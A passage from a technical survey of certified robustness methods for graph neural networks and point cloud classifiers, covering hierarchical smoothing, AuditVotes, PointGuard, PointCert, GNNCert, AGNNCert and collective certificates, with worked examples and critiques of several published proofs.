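$$\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A-\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\Delta)}\right)\right].$$

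For $p=0.9$ and two changed nodes, $\Delta$ is 0.19. If the clean vote is 0.95, the vote among the remaining samples is 0.938, and $\sigma=0.5$ gives a radius of 0.62. With the same clean vote, ordinary Gaussian smoothing would certify a radius of 0.82 for any number of nodes. Hierarchical smoothing is therefore worthwhile only if leaving some nodes clean makes the votes more consistent or allows stronger noise.

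It also has an upper limit on the number of changed nodes, similar to the limit for edge insertions. The noise must reach all $r$ changed nodes in more than half of the samples, so $p^r$ must exceed one half. With $p=0.9$, the limit is six nodes.

Erasing the features of the selected nodes is a special case of the method, for which the condition is $p_A-\Delta>0.5$. In the example, $p_A-\Delta$ is 0.76, which certifies the prediction against any change to the features of two nodes. But a network that receives the features of only a tenth of the nodes is unlikely to reach a vote of 0.95.

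Scholten and colleagues used random flips instead of Gaussian noise for the binary attributes of Cora-ML. The attacker could delete up to 40 attributes at one node. Hierarchical smoothing of a GAT gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than either flipping attributes at all nodes or erasing whole nodes. Selecting nodes with probability 0.81 was among the best settings.

The l2 version's main test used images in which an attacker could change three pixels by a total of 0.35. The proof applies to the rows of any matrix, so it would also cover an attacker who moves a few points in a point cloud by a limited total distance.

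### Rewiring the noisy graphs

AuditVotes, first posted in 2025, tries to limit the accuracy lost to strong noise by repairing each noisy graph before classification. It compares the features of every pair of nodes. It keeps an existing edge only if the similarity of its two nodes exceeds a lower threshold, and adds an edge between any two nodes whose similarity exceeds an upper one. Both thresholds depend on how many edges the noise is expected to add and delete.

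The similarity measure has three versions. JacAug divides the number of words that two papers share by the number that occur in at least one of them. FAEAug and SimAug learn from the training graph which features predict an edge, FAEAug with a small neural network and SimAug with weighted cosine similarities.

The rewiring does not affect the soundness of the certificate. The similarities depend on the features, which the attacker cannot change in this threat model, so the rewiring and the network together form a new base classifier. The sparsity-aware certificate applies to it unchanged.

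AuditVotes also has a confidence filter, which discards votes from noisy graphs on which the network's confidence is below a threshold. The table shows the reported certified accuracies on Cora-ML. The noise uses $p_-=0.8$ and $p_+=0$ for deletions, and $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.2$ for insertions.

| Rewiring | 20 deletions, no filter | 20 deletions, filter | 20 insertions, no filter | 20 insertions, filter |
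|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 57.3% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| JacAug | 63.7% | 69.0% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| FAEAug | 59.3% | 65.3% | 70.1% | 69.9% |
| SimAug | 61.4% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.3% |

Lai and colleagues highlight a 409% increase in certified accuracy for 20 insertions, from 14.0% to 71.3%. The starting accuracy is about what random guessing among seven classes would achieve. With $p_+=0.2$, the noise adds around 560 random edges per node, which leaves a plain GCN with almost no usable information. Nearly all of the increase comes from the rewiring, since SimAug reaches 71.2% without the filter.

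It is less clear how much the rewired classifier still uses the graph. Pairs of nodes above the upper threshold always get an edge, and pairs below the lower threshold never do, regardless of the original graph. In the original Cora-ML graph, 85% of the edges join nodes of the same class. After noise and SimAug rewiring, 92% do, so the new edges reflect the features more than the original citations.

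The certified accuracies also hardly depend on the budget. On Cora-ML, SimAug without the filter falls only from 75.0% with no attack to 71.2% with 20 insertions, and on PubMed it stays at 80.0% throughout. A network that ignores the edges would also have constant accuracy, and would need no certificate against edge changes. Lai and colleagues do not include such a network among their baselines for certified accuracy, so their results do not show what the graph contributes under this noise.

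The filter contributes more for deletions. It raises the reported certified accuracy by five to nine percentage points, so it matters whether the filter's certificate is valid.

### Why filtered votes need a different certificate

Lai and colleagues calculate the vote as a share of the retained samples and use it in the usual certificate. They state as theorems that this is valid for any filter, for both edge flips and Gaussian noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026) showed that it is not valid for Gaussian noise.

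Suppose a filter retains 10% of noisy inputs, and 90% of those receive label A. The probability that a noisy input is both retained and labelled A is then 0.09. The Neyman–Pearson argument limits how fast this joint probability can change as the input is perturbed. It does not limit the 90% share in the same way, because the probability of retention changes too.

Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample with $\sigma=1$. The network labels values below 0 as A and values above 0 as B, and the filter retains only noisy values below −1 or above 1. At the input −0.1, the filter retains a noisy value labeled A with probability 0.184 and one labeled B with probability 0.136. A's share of the retained values is therefore 0.576, which gives a supposed radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the two labels are tied at 0, and B is more likely above it, so the true radius is only 0.1.

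They also prove that no general correction factor can make the method valid. For any share between one half and 1, and any distance, however small, there is a filter and a network with that share and a decision boundary within that distance of the input. The retained shares alone therefore do not guarantee any positive radius. The usual formula is still valid for filters that retain a convex set of inputs, but a confidence filter usually retains separate regions for the different labels.

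To test a real system, Khilji and colleagues used the image classifier released with AuditVotes, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise of 0.25. Its filter keeps noisy images with a confidence above 0.9. They chose 128 images without looking at the model's output and searched near each one for a point with a different label. For 12 images, they found such a point inside the supposedly certified radius and confirmed the change of label with new samples. These cases do not show how common such errors are, but a valid certificate would allow almost none.

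The fault in this non-graph case also occurs with random edge flips. The graph theorem in AuditVotes splits the vote share into contributions from regions of constant likelihood ratio and weights each region by the probability that a noisy graph falls into it. The correct weight is that probability given that the filter retains the noisy graph, which depends on the filter and changes when the attacker changes the graph.

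A small example shows that the theorem is false. Let the noise delete each edge with probability 0.8 and add none. The network gives label A if a certain edge $e$ survives and label B otherwise. The filter retains all graphs with label A, but retains those with label B only if three other particular edges survive. The joint probabilities are

$$P(\text{retained and A}) = 0.2, \qquad P(\text{retained and B}) = 0.8\times 0.2^3 = 0.0064.$$

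The share of A among the retained graphs is $0.2/0.2064$, or 0.969. With this share, the deletion formula gives $1-0.031/0.8^r$, which stays above one half for up to 12 deletions, so the theorem certifies the prediction for 12 deletions. But deleting $e$ alone changes the prediction, because label A then never occurs and every retained vote is for B.

### Repairing the certificate with joint probabilities

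The repair is to keep the discarded samples in the denominator. Dividing both joint probabilities by the probability of retention does not change which is larger, so the filtered classifier predicts the label with the largest joint probability. Each joint probability belongs to a fixed set of noisy inputs, and the usual argument applies to it. Khilji and colleagues prove this for Gaussian noise, where the certified radius is

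$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(s_A)-\Phi^{-1}(s_B)\big],$$

with $s_A$ and $s_B$ as the joint probabilities of the predicted label and its strongest rival. In the one-dimensional example this gives exactly 0.1, the true distance. The calculation needs no additional runs of the network, only the number of discarded samples.

For graphs, the same repair puts the joint probabilities into the greedy procedure for several classes. When the noise only deletes edges, with probability 0.8, the condition for certifying $r$ deletions becomes

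$$s_A - s_B > 1-0.8^r.$$

For a single deletion in the counterexample, the left side is 0.194 and the right side is 0.2, so the repaired certificate correctly covers no deletions.

Under this condition, a filter can help only if it increases the lead $s_A-s_B$, which requires removing more votes for the rival than for the predicted label. Suppose 90% of the noisy graphs receive label A and 10% receive label B. The lead is 0.8, which is enough to certify seven deletions. A filter that removes five percentage points from each label leaves the lead at 0.8, so the valid number is still seven. However, it raises A's share of the remaining votes to 94.4%, from which the faulty calculation would certify nine deletions.

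On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered certified accuracy. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the filtered classifier had a certified accuracy of 32.0% when calculated with joint probabilities, compared with 39.2% for ordinary smoothing without a filter. The faulty calculation gave 60.1% for the same filtered classifier. Khilji and colleagues also compared nine confidence thresholds on separate data and found that not filtering at all worked best.

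The figures for AuditVotes without the filter do not depend on the faulty theorem. Without the filter, the main result for 20 insertions on Cora-ML is 71.2% instead of 71.3%. For 20 deletions, the best valid figure in the table is 63.7%, from JacAug, instead of 69.0%. The higher figures with the filter are not certified accuracies unless a recalculation with joint probabilities confirms them.

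## Voting over subsets of points or parts of a graph

Voting over small parts of a point cloud can certify a prediction against dozens of freely moved points, because parts without a changed point keep their votes. In practice, smoothing with Gaussian noise does not certify against even one such point. The proof for voting only has to count the votes that an attacker can change. Voting also works for graphs, although messages between nodes make it harder to confine a change to one part.

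### Random subsets of points

PointGuard draws many random subsets of $k$ points from a cloud of $n$, classifies each with an ordinary network, and returns the most frequent label. Let $p$ be the probability that a random subset receives the top label, and $q$ the probability that it receives the runner-up.

Suppose an attacker modifies $r$ points. A random subset avoids all of them with probability

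$$s = \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The attacker can influence only the remaining share, $1-s$. In the worst case, all of these subsets vote for the top label before the attack and for the runner-up afterwards, which reduces the lead by twice their share. The prediction therefore stays the same if

$$p - q > 2(1-s).$$

Liu and colleagues derive this condition from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but for subsets it comes down to counting. With $n=2048$, $k=16$ and $r=30$,

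$$s = \frac{2018}{2048}\cdot\frac{2017}{2047}\cdots\frac{2003}{2033} \approx 0.789,$$

so the top label must lead by about 0.42. A vote of 70% to 20% is enough, but 60% to 25% is not.

Deletions do less harm because the attacker can remove the share $1-s$ of the subsets but cannot make them vote for the runner-up. The condition is therefore $p-q > 1-s$. If the attacker adds $r$ points, the old subsets keep their votes but make up only a share $a = \binom{n}{k}/\binom{n+r}{k}$ of all subsets. The new subsets may all vote for the runner-up, so the condition is $a(p-q) > 1-a$, or $p-q > 1/a-1$.

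The table gives the required lead for 30 points, and the largest number of points that PointGuard can certify if all 10,000 sampled subsets receive the same label. The error probability is 0.0001 per cloud, as in the experiments.

| Change | Required lead for 30 points | Most points certified by a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | 0.42 | 86 |
| Added | 0.26 | 90 |
| Deleted | 0.21 | about 630 |

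An attacker who mixes the three kinds of change does no more harm than one who modifies $r$ points, as long as $s$ is above one half.

On ModelNet40, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% for 30 modified points, and 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5% for 50, 100 and 150 deleted points. DUP-Net scored slightly higher under a known deletion attack, at 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7%, but its figures are upper bounds on accuracy under attack, whereas PointGuard's are lower bounds.

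Reducing the subset size $k$ lowers accuracy without an attack, because each subset shows less of the shape, but improves robustness, because each subset is less likely to contain a modified point. For a cloud of $n$ points, a unanimous vote can certify robustness to at most roughly $0.69\,n/k$ modified points. With 2,048 points, this limit is 86 for subsets of 16 points, 43 for subsets of 32, and 5 for subsets of 256. Training the base network on random subsets instead of whole clouds substantially raised certified accuracy.

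Liu and colleagues also prove that the certificate is tight. For any larger budget, they construct a base classifier that fits the estimated vote shares and an attacked cloud on which the top label loses or ties. The theorem requires that the top label's lower bound and the runner-up's upper bound sum to at most 1, and that the top label's lower bound and the upper bounds for all other labels sum to at least 1.

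The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. The constructed classifier can label each subset independently of all others, so moving one point very slightly may change its vote on a subset containing that point. PointNet's features change gradually as a point moves, and many points have no effect on its max-pooling output. A proof that used these properties might give a stronger certificate.

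### Hashed groups of points

PointCert removes the randomness by dividing the cloud into $m$ non-overlapping groups. It writes a point's coordinates as a string, computes the string's MD5 hash (a large integer that looks random but depends only on the string), and takes the remainder after division by $m$ as the group number. The base network classifies each nonempty group, and PointCert outputs the most frequent label.

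Fixing PointGuard's random seed would also make it deterministic, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, one added point could then influence every subset in the worst case. With the hash, a point's group depends only on its own coordinates, so adding a point doesn't move the others to different groups.

Let $\tau$ be the number of votes that one changed point can alter, which is 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for modifications or a mixture. If the top label has $M_y$ votes and the runner-up has $M_l$, the certificate covers

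$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_y - M_l - b}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

changed points, where $b$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. PointCert breaks ties by a fixed order of the labels, since a random choice would make the guarantee probabilistic again.

Suppose ten groups vote 8 to 2 for "chair" over "table", and "chair" wins ties. Three added points can change the vote to 5–5 at worst, so the certificate covers three additions. Modifying one point can change two votes, which leaves "chair" ahead 6–4 at worst. Modifying two points can change four votes and reverse the result, so the certificate covers only one modification.

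An attacker who knows the hash function can choose which groups to hit. With 400 groups, finding coordinates that fall into a particular group takes about 400 attempts on average. The certificate still holds, because it already assumes that every changed vote goes from the top label to the runner-up, but knowing the hash function makes this worst case realistic. Zhang and colleagues prove that their certificate is also tight if nothing is assumed about the base classifier.

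Groups should be similar in size, because the network is more likely to misclassify very small ones. A simpler hash, based on the first digits of the average coordinate, produced less even groups and lower certified accuracy than MD5.

### Three ways to deploy PointCert

A network trained on complete clouds performs poorly on small groups of points. Zhang and colleagues consider a company that trains the network and a customer who uses it with PointCert, and compare three arrangements:

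- The company trains the network in the ordinary way, and the customer applies it directly to the groups. This gave the lowest certified accuracy.
- The company trains the network on groups of points, each with the label of its original cloud. This gave the highest.
- The customer keeps the ordinary network but puts a completion network in front of it, which reconstructs a full shape from each group. The results were in between.

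The completion network does not weaken the certificate, because it processes each group separately and an unchanged group still produces the same completed shape. Its training loss combines the distance between the completed and original clouds with the classifier's error on the completed clouds. If the customer can only query the company's classifier, the completion network can be trained with a copy of the classifier that has been fitted to its outputs, with similar results.

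With 10,000 points per cloud, 400 groups and a network trained on groups, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% on ModelNet40 when an attacker could change any 50 points. Classifying a cloud took about half a second.

### The comparison with PointGuard

In the same test, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 0% because of the subset size Zhang and colleagues chose. Their subsets of 256 points avoid 27 modified points less than half the time, so PointGuard cannot certify robustness to more than 26 modified points, even if the network labels every subset correctly.

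The strength of these certificates depends on the share of votes that a changed point can affect. The PointCert paper instead explains its advantage over PointGuard by the number of votes, which is one or two for PointCert and many for PointGuard. With 400 groups of about 25 points each, PointCert needs a lead of 200 votes, or 0.5 of the total, to certify 50 modified points. PointGuard with subsets of 25 points would need a lead of only 0.24. When an attacker replaces a point, the new point enters exactly those random subsets that contained the old one, whereas under PointCert's hash it can enter a second group and corrupt that vote too.

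Zhang and colleagues chose subsets of 256 points for PointGuard because smaller ones made it less accurate than PointCert without an attack. They attribute this loss to sampling error in the vote shares, but with 10,000 samples that error is at most about 2.3 percentage points per share. A group selected by MD5 is statistically much like a random subset of the same size, so the two methods should be similarly accurate at 25 points. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, PointGuard with subsets of 16 points was only slightly less accurate than an undefended PointNet. The gap may come from differences in training, and the result of 79% to 0% is weak evidence for hashing itself. Hashing more clearly helps by giving a guarantee without an error probability and by requiring 400 runs of the network instead of 10,000.

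### Dividing the edges or attributes of a graph

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a hash to certify the label of a whole graph. To protect against edge changes, it hashes the indices of each edge's two nodes, smaller index first, and uses the result to assign the edge to one of 30 subgraphs. Every subgraph keeps all nodes and their attributes but only about a thirtieth of the edges. Adding or deleting an edge changes one subgraph, so it can change only that subgraph's vote.

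To protect against attribute changes, GNNCert instead keeps all edges in every subgraph but includes each node's attributes in only one subgraph and sets them to zero in the others. An attacker who rewrites all of a node's attributes can then change at most one vote.

Combining the two divisions gives $30 \times 30 = 900$ subgraphs. Changing one edge or one node's attributes affects 30 of them. If the vote is unanimous, the prediction stays the same when slightly less than half of the 900 votes change, or exactly half if the top label wins ties, so the certificate covers at most 15 changes in total.

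The printed theorem can overstate the certified budget by one edge. Suppose a graph with two possible labels receives 24 votes to 6. Nine changed votes produce a tie, so the certificate should cover nine edge changes if the predicted label wins ties and eight if it does not. The theorem gives nine in both cases, although the inequality in its proof gives the correct numbers. If the program follows the theorem, some reported budgets are one edge too high.

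Without an attack, GNNCert was at most 3% less accurate than an ordinary network on six of eight datasets, and up to 15% less accurate on the other two, NCI1 and REDDIT-B. Its certified accuracy on MUTAG was 92% against one edge change. A version that assigns whole nodes to subgraphs had a certified accuracy of 59% on MUTAG against an attacker who can add or delete one node with any edges.

GNNCert also certified more than random edge flips in most cases, and needed 8 seconds for the MUTAG test graphs instead of 38 or more. But Xia and colleagues ran the sparsity-aware method of Bojchevski and colleagues with the same probability, 0.3, for adding and deleting edges. This makes its noise identical to that of Wang and colleagues, so the experiment does not show how GNNCert compares with well-chosen sparsity-aware noise. The base networks for these two methods were still 68% and 89% accurate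 on MUTAG, so something other than the noise must have differed.

### Keeping messages inside one subgraph

Classifying single nodes is harder because every subgraph that votes must contain the target node. If a hash divided the nodes into separate subgraphs, the target would appear in only one and receive one vote. Keeping all nodes in every subgraph, but giving subgraph $i$ only the edges that touch group $i$, does not work either. If an attacker changes a node in group 2 that has neighbours in groups 1, 3 and 4, its messages reach those neighbours in subgraphs 1, 3 and 4 as well as in subgraph 2.

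*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) solves this by treating each undirected edge as two directed ones. Subgraph $i$ contains all nodes but only the edges that leave nodes of group $i$, so a node can send messages in only one subgraph, however many neighbours it has. The paper compares this division, which it calls node-centric, with an edge-centric one that assigns edges to subgraphs as GNNCert does.

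Suppose a target node has neighbour $a$ in group 1 and neighbours $b$ and $c$ in group 2. The target receives a message from $a$ in subgraph 1 and messages from $b$ and $c$ in subgraph 2. In all other subgraphs it has only its own attributes. If an attacker adds a node with a thousand edges, that node sends messages in only one subgraph, so at most one of the target's votes changes. Under the edge-centric division, the thousand edges would be spread over nearly all subgraphs.

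The node-centric proof also requires that a message's weight not depend on how many other nodes the sender reaches. A mean over incoming messages satisfies this condition. The usual GCN weights satisfy it only if the degrees count only incoming edges.

To certify whole graphs, the node-centric division also removes all nodes outside group $i$ from subgraph $i$. Otherwise, each node's attributes would enter the average over nodes in every subgraph. To replace some of the lost connections, the division adds a node without attributes and an edge to it from each remaining node.

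The certificate for both divisions has the same form as PointCert's. It guarantees the prediction as long as the number of votes that change is at most half the winning class's lead. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of division to training graphs.

### Changes that reach every vote

Li and Wang describe their certificates as covering arbitrary changes to edges, nodes and attributes, but the certificates for node classification are valid only if the target node's own attributes stay fixed. The proofs show that a node without outgoing edges cannot influence *other* nodes. They do not account for the target's own attributes, which are present in every subgraph under both divisions. An attacker who changes these attributes can therefore change all votes, although the theorem for the node-centric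 division allows for only one changed vote. As a result, the certificates do not cover one of Li and Wang's own examples, a fake user who edits their profile to avoid detection.

The edge-centric certificate for whole graphs has a larger gap. Every subgraph keeps all nodes, and the network averages over them. An attacker can inject a single node with no edges and extreme attributes, which shifts the average in every subgraph. The theorem counts only the edges of injected nodes, so this attack counts as zero changes. The edge-centric division lacks the removal step that closes this gap in the node-centric division.

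The table gives the correct maximum number of votes that each change can alter. The node that changes has $d$ edges.

| Change | Node label, edge-centric | Node label, node-centric | Graph label, edge-centric | Graph label, node-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge added or deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A node added or deleted (not the target) | $d$ | 1 | All | 1 |
| Attributes of a node (not the target) | $d$ | 1 | All | 1 |
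| Attributes of the target | All | All | – | – |

Li and Wang report that on PROTEINS, both of their divisions tolerate up to 15 combined changes to edges and attributes, compared with 7 for GNNCert. By this count, only the figure for the node-centric division is a certificate.

Against injected nodes with up to five edges each, the node-centric division certified many more node labels than an earlier method that deletes nodes and edges at random. It took about 7 seconds on Cora-ML, compared with 1,658 seconds for the random method. The gap in the proof does not affect these results, because they do not involve the target's attributes.

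### How much of the graph the votes still use

More subgraphs allow a larger budget but leave fewer edges in each. The table shows the accuracy without an attack of an ordinary GCN and of both divisions. The run times suggest 300 subgraphs per prediction, though the paper gives 30 for nodes and 300 for whole graphs, apparently in the wrong order. The last column estimates how many of the 300 votes can include a message from any neighbour, for a node with the average number of neighbours.

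| Dataset | Neighbours per node | GCN | Edge-centric | Node-centric | Votes that include a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 66% | 65% | 67% | 3 |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 86% | 81% | 82% | 4 or 5 |
| Cora-ML | 5.6 | 73% | 70% | 68% | 5 or 6 |
| Amazon-C | 71.5 | 81% | 76% | 76% | 64 |

The loss of accuracy is modest, but on the three citation networks at least 98% of the votes for an average node come from its own attributes alone. The voting classifier is therefore close to a network that ignores the edges. Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for node classification at a budget of 200 changes. Certifying 200 changes requires at least 400 votes, so an even smaller share of them can depend on the graph. As with AuditVotes, the baselines do not include a network trained on attributes alone.

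The loss of accuracy on Cora-ML may also be larger than it appears, because the ordinary GCN was only 73% accurate with labels for 30% of the nodes. Zügner and Günnemann's GCN was 83% accurate on unlabelled nodes with labels for only 10%.

For whole graphs, the node-centric division discards even more of the structure, because it keeps an edge only if both nodes belong to the same group. With 30 groups, about 29 of every 30 edges appear in no subgraph. An average PROTEINS graph has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so each subgraph has about 1.3 of the original nodes, and only two or three edges remain across all the subgraphs. Accuracy was still 75% both with and without the division, which suggests that the edges add little on this dataset.

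Votes can use more of the graph's structure when the graph is denser. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products with about 50 neighbours each, Li and Wang used 80 subgraphs, so nearly half of the votes for an average product can use information from a neighbour. Accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, and the time to classify the test products rose from 1.1 to 107 seconds.

Lai and colleagues use the rewiring step of AuditVotes to add edges to the sparse subgraphs. Adding this step to GNNCert raised accuracy without an attack by 12.7% and certified accuracy by 13.9% on Cora-ML. The certificate against edge changes remains valid, as it does with random flips, but it would no longer cover attribute changes, because a node with altered attributes could gain new edges in every subgraph.

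### What renumbering does to the guarantee

PointCert groups points by hashing their coordinates, so shuffling the rows of the coordinate matrix leaves the same points in each group. If the base network is permutation-invariant, PointCert is too. PointGuard's vote shares do not depend on the order of the points either, because every subset of $k$ points is equally likely.

The hash depends on the exact coordinates, so moving the whole cloud by a thousandth of its width, or storing the coordinates with fewer digits, gives almost every point a new string and a new group. Most predictions will probably stay the same because the new groups are statistically similar to the old ones, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

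A GNNCert or AGNNCert classifier is not permutation-invariant, even when its base network is, because it divides the graph by hashing node indices. Consider three nodes in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, and suppose the hash assigns the pair 1–2 to the first subgraph and the pairs 1–3 and 2–3 to the second. Each subgraph then has one edge. If nodes 2 and 3 swap numbers, the edges become 1–3 and 2–3. Both are now in the second subgraph and the first has none, so the two votes may change even though the graph is the same.

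The certificate still holds as long as every node the attacker leaves alone keeps its number. This is plausible in a social network where each account has a permanent identifier, but less so for graphs whose nodes have no natural numbering, such as molecules or programs. In Li and Wang's experiments on vulnerable C and C++ code, the nodes are statements. If their numbers follow the order of the code, inserting one line at the top renumbers all later statements and can reassign every edge, even though the certificate counts only one new node and its edges. Li and Wang acknowledge this problem only for tasks that compare two programs.

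Xia and colleagues tested whether the order of node indices matters by putting the larger index first in each edge's string. Certified accuracy on MUTAG stayed at 92%, but this test leaves the node numbering unchanged. Their comparison of three hash functions comes closer to testing the effect of renumbering, because a new hash function reassigns the edges much as a random renumbering would. Certified accuracy was again similar, but similar average accuracy does not show that each graph keeps its label, and a certificate has to hold for each graph.

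Hashing a node's attributes instead of its index would restore the symmetry. But nodes with equal attributes would always fall into the same group, making the groups less even. An attacker who changed a node's attributes could also move its edges to another subgraph, so each such change would have to be counted as affecting at least two votes, like a modified point in PointCert.

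## Certifying many nodes at once and using the locality of messages

All node predictions in a graph come from the same input, but the certificates described so far treat each node separately. The number of certified nodes is a lower bound on how many predictions stay the same under attack, but it is usually pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose a different perturbed graph for each node. A collective certificate instead bounds how many predictions a single shared perturbation can change.

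For example, a one-layer network on a ring of five nodes with directed edges 1→2→3→4→5→1 classifies each node using only its own attributes and those of its predecessor. Suppose that the attacker can flip one attribute, and that flipping any attribute a node uses can change its label. Certifying each node separately then certifies none of them, because the attacker can change any one of the labels. But a flip affects only the node where it occurs and that node's successor, so at least three of the five labels stay the same under any attack.

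The guarantee gives a number of surviving labels but does not identify which nodes keep theirs. An attacker who only wants to change node 4's label can still do so with one flip. Collective certificates are useful against attackers who want to do widespread damage.

### The integer programme

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2021) turns this idea into an optimisation problem. Let $R_n$ be the receptive field of node $n$, the set of nodes that can influence its prediction. A separate certificate, such as one from sparsity-aware smoothing, gives $p_n$, the smallest number of flips that the certificate does not cover.

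Only flips inside $R_n$ count toward $p_n$. To see why, undo all flips outside $R_n$. This cannot affect the prediction at $n$, and if fewer than $p_n$ flips remain, the separate certificate guarantees the label. If the attacker makes $b_m$ flips at node $m$ and $Q$ in total, the number of broken predictions is at most

$$\max \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in R_n} b_m \ge p_n t_n \;\text{ for every } n, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le Q.$$

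The variable $t_n$ is 1 if the attacker makes enough flips to exceed node $n$'s certificate, and 0 otherwise.

Solving this exactly takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let $b_m$ and $t_n$ take fractional values. The resulting linear programme never underestimates the damage, so the certificate remains sound. Suppose breaking a node in the ring takes two flips and the attacker has three. No placement of three flips breaks more than two nodes. The linear programme can put 0.6 flips at each node, so every receptive field contains 1.2 flips and every $t_n$ is 0.6. It therefore counts three broken nodes and guarantees two surviving labels instead of three.

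Further linear constraints can limit the changes at each node or the number of nodes the attacker controls, even if the separate certificates do not support such limits. On Cora-ML, allowing only one edge deletion per node more than doubled the certified share at a total budget of 1,000 deletions.

For a smoothed GCN on Citeseer, the average certified budget rose from 7.18 attribute deletions with separate certificates to 351.73 with the collective certificate. With the dual bound of Zügner and Günnemann as the separate certificate, it rose from 17.12 to 971.36 attribute insertions, with at most 21 per node. Solving the linear programmes took less than half a second on Citeseer and 336 seconds for a smoothed GCN on the larger PubMed graph.

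A budget of 351 deletions is about one deletion for every six nodes in the graph, and no single node became more robust. These averages weight each budget by the share of nodes certified at it, so a small share that stays certified at very large budgets can raise them considerably.

The method does not help against edge insertions because they can bring any node into any receptive field of a two-layer network. Every $R_n$ must then contain the whole graph, and the collective certificate gives the same result as counting separate certificates.

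### Different noise for each prediction

A receptive field only records whether a node can influence a prediction, but many networks use the whole graph and rely mostly on nearby nodes. For these networks, *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) adds little noise to the parts of the input that matter most for a prediction and more noise elsewhere. Each prediction, or group of predictions, has its own noise levels.

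With Gaussian noise, let $\sigma_d$ be the noise level for input entry $d$, $\delta_d$ the attacker's change to that entry, and $q$ the vote for the predicted label. The prediction is robust if

$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)^2.$$

Consider two nodes with one numerical attribute each. To classify either node, the method adds noise of 0.2 to that node's own attribute and noise of 1 to the other's. If both votes are 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.64. Changing one node's attribute by 0.256 is enough to exceed that node's certificate, but exceeding both certificates takes a total l2 change of at least 0.355. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 may therefore be able to change either node's prediction, but cannot change both.

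If the noise were 0.2 everywhere, both predictions would have a certified radius of 0.256. Any change of length 0.3 would exceed both radii, so a collective calculation would gain nothing. When the noise levels differ, a linear programme like the previous one can find the attacker's best way to divide the budget, with the weights $1/\sigma_d^2$ in place of receptive fields.

For binary attributes, the method averages the network's class scores instead of its votes and derives the certificate from their mean and variance. In the main graph experiment, Schuchardt and colleagues divided Citeseer into five clusters. When classifying nodes in one cluster, they deleted more attributes from clusters with fewer links to it. The base network averaged its predictions with PageRank weights, so its receptive field was not small.

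Against attribute deletions, localized smoothing gave higher accuracy and larger certified budgets than applying the same noise to all nodes. Some of the improvement came from the new variance-based certificate, which was better than the older one even when all nodes received equal noise. On Cora-ML, certified budgets rose by at least 50%, but accuracy fell by 8.6%. Results for insertions were weaker, largely because the variance-based certificate is loose when the noise rarely adds attributes.

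Each cluster also needs its own noisy samples. On Citeseer, each prediction used 100,000 of the 500,000 total samples. In image segmentation, where the method used 15 noise distributions, ordinary smoothing was mostly better when both methods processed the same number of noisy images.

### Intercepting messages from attacked nodes

Locality can also strengthen the certificate for a single node. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can rewrite all attributes of $\rho$ nodes but cannot change edges. Their noise deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and masks all attributes of each node with probability $p_a$.

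An attacked node can affect the target's vote only if its attributes are unmasked and its message reaches the target. Let $\Delta$ be the largest probability, over all choices of $\rho$ nodes, that at least one such message arrives. As with PointGuard, the prediction is robust if its lead over the runner-up exceeds $2\Delta$.

Suppose an attacked node $w$ reaches the target $v$ only through the path $w \to u \to v$. With $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$, a setting from the experiments, the message arrives with probability

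$$(1-0.31)^2 \times (1-0.794) \approx 0.098.$$

A lead of 0.20 is therefore enough to certify the prediction. Masking $u$ would not stop the message, because $u$ still passes on what it receives. If $w$ were a direct neighbour with no other path to $v$, the probability would be 0.142 and the required lead 0.28. If the attacker controlled the target, edge deletions would not help, and the required lead would be 0.41.

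For several paths, the certificate multiplies the probabilities that each one fails, as if the paths were independent. For one attacked node $w$, this gives

$$\Delta_w \le (1-p_a)\Big[1-\prod_{\text{paths } q}\big(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\big)\Big],$$

where $|q|$ is the number of edges in path $q$. For several attacked nodes, $\Delta$ is at most $1-\prod_i(1-\Delta_i)$, with the product over the $\rho$ nodes with the largest probabilities. Scholten and colleagues justify the products by comparing events in pairs, which is not sufficient for three or more events. The bounds are still correct. Each surviving edge or unmasked node can only make messages more likely to arrive, and Harris's inequality covers any number of such events.

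The certificate cannot cover more attacked nodes once $\Delta$ reaches one half, even if the vote is unanimous. In the example setting, the limit is six attacked nodes that are two steps away with one path each, so taking many more samples helps little. On Cora-ML, 2,000 samples were enough, and certification took 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for random flips with a million samples.

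Removing edges before classification leaves fewer messages to intercept. Cutting the directed edges in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606 significantly increased the share of nodes certified against attacks from two steps away, while accuracy stayed at 80%. The certificate then assumes the attacker cannot influence which edges the preprocessing removes.

### Injected nodes

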